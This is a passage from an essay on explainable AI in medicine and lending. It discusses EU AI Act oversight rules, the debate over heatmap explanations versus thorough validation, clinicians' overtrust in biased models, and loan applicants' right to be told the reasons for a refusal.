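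In the EU, manufacturers need clinical evidence that a medical device performs as intended. For AI devices that require an outside assessment, the AI Act will also require that hospitals can interpret the output and that the people overseeing the system can recognise their own tendency to trust it too much. A Grad-CAM heatmap arguably helps hospitals interpret the output, but the Michigan trial suggests it does little to help people notice when they trust a system too much. Clinicians in the trial followed a biased model almost as readily with a heatmap showing that it relied on the wrong part of the image as without one.

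Patients get less from these rules than loan applicants do. Article 86 excludes most diagnostic devices because the Act regulates them as products rather than through its list of high-risk uses. If a neural network misreads a scan, the patient would usually have to rely on the doctor's ordinary duty to explain a diagnosis.

### Validation or explanation

Whether regulators should ask for more explanation in medicine is disputed. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) argued against this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, at least for decisions about individual patients. A heatmap on a chest X-ray doesn't show whether the network responded to the density of the lung, the outline of the heart or a flaw in the image. Doctors assume it responded to whatever they would have looked for themselves, so a heatmap in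 the right place confirms what they already believe.

They recommend thorough testing instead, on the hospital's own patients and on patients elsewhere. They still see a use for explanations in finding faults during development and in auditing a system as a whole. Medicine already accepts unexplained treatments to some extent, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

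The experiments support the first half of this argument well. Explanations raised trust more reliably than they helped clinicians catch errors, and in some studies the most persuasive explanations did the most harm.

The most practical reply from defenders of explanation is that good validation is scarce. Hardly any of the dental imaging studies tested their model on outside data, and many FDA summaries don't give a study design. A doctor who can't see the validation may reasonably want some other check, but this is a better argument for requiring the missing tests than for accepting a heatmap instead.

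A second reply is that validation measures average performance. A model that is right for 95% of patients can be wrong for a particular patient, perhaps because she has a pacemaker and few patients in the study did. A faithful explanation could in principle reveal this to a doctor who read it critically. Confidence levels, or a warning that a patient is unlike those in the training data, address the problem more directly, although they can also fail.

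The pneumonia network that relied on hospitals' metal tokens illustrates both positions. The developers needed tests at other hospitals to discover that it performed badly there, and they needed to examine what it had used to learn why and what to fix.

Rudin proposes avoiding the choice between testing and explaining by using interpretable models, which people can both validate and read. This is feasible for risk scores based on a few blood tests, but much harder for raw images, where the case for testing over explaining is strongest.

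The argument for validation applies only partly to lending. A lender can test its model thoroughly, as a hospital can, and supervisors may care more about those tests than about SHAP charts. But while a patient wants a correct diagnosis, a refused applicant also has a legal right to know the reasons for the decision, partly to find mistakes in the file and partly to expose discrimination. The lender must give accurate reasons even if its model predicts default accurately in every branch.
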